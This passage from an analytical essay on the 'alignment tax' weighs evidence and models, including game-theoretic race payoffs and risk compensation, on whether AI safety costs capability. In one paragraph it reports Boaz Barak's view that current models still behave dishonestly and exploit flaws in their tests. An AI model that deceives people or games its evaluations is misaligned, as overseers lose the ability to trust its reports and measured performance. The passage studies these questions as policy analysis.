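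Young also predicts that overlap will shrink only partly as models grow. Some overlap exists only because a model has to fit many unrelated features into limited space. If 40 unrelated capabilities share a space of 4,000 dimensions, they add about 40/4,000, or 0.01, to the tax rate, and doubling the dimensions halves that. Other overlap comes from the tasks themselves and would remain in a model of any size. For example, a student and a poisoner need some of the same chemistry.

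The theory assumes that safety and capability correspond to straight directions. Researchers have found such a direction for refusing requests, but a finer distinction, such as whether a chemistry question is for homework or part of a plot, may need many directions. The theory covers only small changes to a model and its average behaviour, so it hardly applies to a determined attacker looking for the worst case. It also assumes that somebody has already identified the right safety direction, which may be the hardest part. Young ran no new experiments and acknowledges that many other theories would fit the existing results as well. A real test would be to measure the angles in several models before safety training and see whether they predict which abilities suffer.

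### The case that the trade-off is overstated

Some researchers think that good alignment work usually makes AI more capable and that the word "tax" puts developers off. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* makes this argument to American policymakers. Its main example is human-feedback training, which began as a way to make models less harmful. Leading laboratories now use it because customers prefer the results. The essay quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper that found alignment training improved large models. In that study, it made small models worse, so whether alignment training helps or hurts capability can depend on a model's size.

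The argument also rests on what buyers want. Suppose a firm uses an agent to process 1,000 invoices a day, and each one completed correctly saves $2. One agent completes 950 correctly but sends ten payments to the wrong place, at a cost of $500 each, so the firm loses $3,100 a day. A more cautious agent completes 930 correctly and makes one such mistake, so the firm gains $1,360 a day. The firm would choose the cautious agent even though it completes fewer invoices.

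AE Studio lists ten papers in which alignment methods appear to improve performance. One is the study by Lin and colleagues, which found that alignment caused a pronounced loss of performance that their method reduced but did not eliminate. Another describes a way for a model to generate and refine several solutions to a planning problem, which most people would call capability research. AE Studio works on alignment and wants more public money for it, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It concedes that not every alignment technique will improve performance. The experiments on small models give good support to its more modest claim that safety does not always reduce performance.

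### Replies

Even if safety training didn't make a model less capable, people would still have to decide how to use it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that some trade-offs between safety and capability are unavoidable because operators can always choose safer or more powerful settings. For example, they can let an agent act alone or make it wait for a person to approve each step. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each check takes a minute, approving them all would take someone more than three hours a day.

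Qwen3-8B has such a setting, which lets users switch its step-by-step reasoning on or off. Jia and colleagues found that its safety score on questions about deception was 0.90 with the reasoning off and 0.71 with it on. Byrnes's argument is consistent with safety sometimes requiring only a small loss of capability. Better alignment may let an operator choose a more useful setting at the same level of risk, but the operator still has to choose between more usefulness and less risk.

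Another reply is that some of the evidence that safety and capability improve together may reflect only greater capability. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability. A test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, for instance, partly measures how much it knows. A laboratory could therefore report progress in safety when it had only built a more capable model. For some dangers, including knowledge useful for making weapons, the correlation was weak or negative. To count as evidence for a negative alignment tax, an alignment method should make a model safer than other models of similar capability.

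In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications. But he thinks alignment is improving too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes. People use models for increasingly important work, while the models still behave dishonestly, exploit flaws in their tests and fail to resist determined attackers. The graphs are "fake" because they show his intuitions rather than measured data.

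Barak's view is compatible with a negative tax. Suppose a new model makes half as many dangerous mistakes per task as the last one, but people give it tasks in which each mistake does ten times as much damage. The new model is more capable and better aligned, but the expected harm per task is five times as high.

### A tax that changes with capability

Estimates from current models may also be a poor guide to later ones. Cotton-Barratt, who made the case for early safety work, proposed in 2024 treating the tax as a function of capability. At each level of a dangerous technology, the tax is the investment in safety needed by that point to avert the danger, divided by the total investment in capability.

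Some safety problems only need to be solved once. After engineers learned how to build with fire-resistant materials, they could use them in ever larger buildings. Other problems, such as computer security, grow with the technology because every new feature gives attackers something else to try. Many problems are a mixture, and the extra work they require rises to a peak before settling at a lower, permanent level.

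| Capability spending so far | Safety spending needed by then | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | 5% |
| $10 billion | $3 billion | 30% |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | 5% |

A company that always spent 10% as much on safety as on capability would have twice the safety budget it needed at the first level. At the second, it would have $1 billion but need $3 billion. At the third, it would again have more than enough, if nothing had gone wrong in between. It would do better to plan for the peak than to keep to a constant share, which is another reason to start research early.

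Cotton-Barratt guesses that making AI safe will require the greatest sacrifice when systems are mildly to moderately superhuman. Nobody has measured how the sacrifice changes as AI becomes more capable, and it also depends on how much risk a society accepts. If he is right, a one-point loss from making a small model safer in 2026 shows only how much safety requires at an early stage.

### Why a small cost can matter in a race

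When safeguards make a model less capable, developers can find ways to reduce the loss or agree to accept it. Agreement is hard when a small lead in capability wins a lot of business. Suppose two laboratories have equally good models and share a market worth $10 billion a year. Proper safeguards lower a model's score by one point. If both laboratories use them, or neither does, they split the market equally. If only one skips them, its higher score wins it $7 billion in sales and leaves the other with $3 billion.

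Skipping the safeguards also raises the yearly chance that a laboratory's model causes a disaster from 1% to 5%. A disaster costs that laboratory $10 billion, so its expected yearly loss rises from $0.1 billion to $0.5 billion. The table gives the expected income of laboratory A, then of laboratory B, in billions of dollars.

| | B uses safeguards | B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses safeguards** | 4.9 and 4.9 | 2.9 and 6.5 |
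| **A skips them** | 6.5 and 2.9 | 4.5 and 4.5 |

A and B each earn $1.6 billion more by skipping the safeguards, whatever the other does. If each considers only its own income, both skip them and earn $4.5 billion each, less than the $4.9 billion each would have earned if both had kept them. When both skip them, the chance of at least one disaster in a year also rises from 2% to almost 10%.

The result depends much more on how many customers a one-point lead attracts than on the lead itself. If the lead moved less than $0.4 billion of sales, neither laboratory would gain by skipping the safeguards. A law requiring both to use the safeguards, or a reliable agreement to do so, would leave both better off. Liability would also work, but only if a disaster cost the company more than $50 billion, because otherwise the extra 4% risk would not outweigh $2 billion of sales. If buyers could see which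 model was safer and cared about it, as in the invoice example, the safer laboratory might win the larger share.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a more general race in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much of its progress to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster. They found that more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. It also grows when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much safety it must give up to win.

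Real races between AI developers are less stark, because developers release many models, customers use several at once, and a company that causes an accident may lose their trust. OpenAI paused in 2026, which a laboratory that cared only about next year's sales might not have done. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised to slow down alone.

### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

Making safety easier to achieve may not always help, because people often take more risk once they feel protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving so much more dangerously that it saved no lives overall. Later studies generally found a smaller effect, so the equipment did save lives, though perhaps fewer than engineers had expected.

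An AI developer could respond in the same way. Suppose laboratory A can connect its agents to any number *x* of sensitive systems, such as payment networks, and earns $1 million a year from each. The chance of a disaster is *hx*², because an agent with access to more systems can combine them in more ways. A disaster still costs the laboratory $10 billion. Writing *b* for the income from each system and *L* for the cost of a disaster, its expected profit is:

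*bx* − *Lhx*²

Expected profit is highest when *x* = *b* / (2*Lh*). If *h* is 0.0000005, the laboratory connects 100 systems and the yearly chance of disaster is 0.5%. Suppose researchers then invent a safeguard that halves *h* and costs nothing. With 100 systems the risk would fall to 0.25%, but the laboratory now earns most by connecting 200. Doing so doubles its expected profit, from $50 million to $100 million, and raises the risk of disaster from the original 0.5% to 1%.

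Most of that risk may fall on other people. If a disaster also cost the public $90 billion, the public's expected loss would rise from $450 million to $900 million a year.

The outcome would be different if the laboratory gained less from each new system than from the last. If its income rose with the logarithm of the number of systems, greater use would cancel the safeguard's benefit and the risk would stay at 0.5%. If income levelled off faster than that, the safeguard would reduce the risk. Safeguards can also help if the developer would expand anyway because it feared its competitors more than a disaster.

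OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. The model's filters on requests about cyberattacks made the public version safer than an unfiltered one, but OpenAI might not have released the model at all without them. Judging the filters' net effect would require knowing what the company would have done otherwise.

A regulator could keep more of the benefit by limiting exposure as well as requiring safeguards. In the example, a rule that limited the laboratory to 100 systems until it had operated safely for a year would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.25%, and its profit would still rise from $50 million to $75 million. The foundation could similarly ask the team studying general-purpose models what developers will feel safe enough to do next if its research succeeds.
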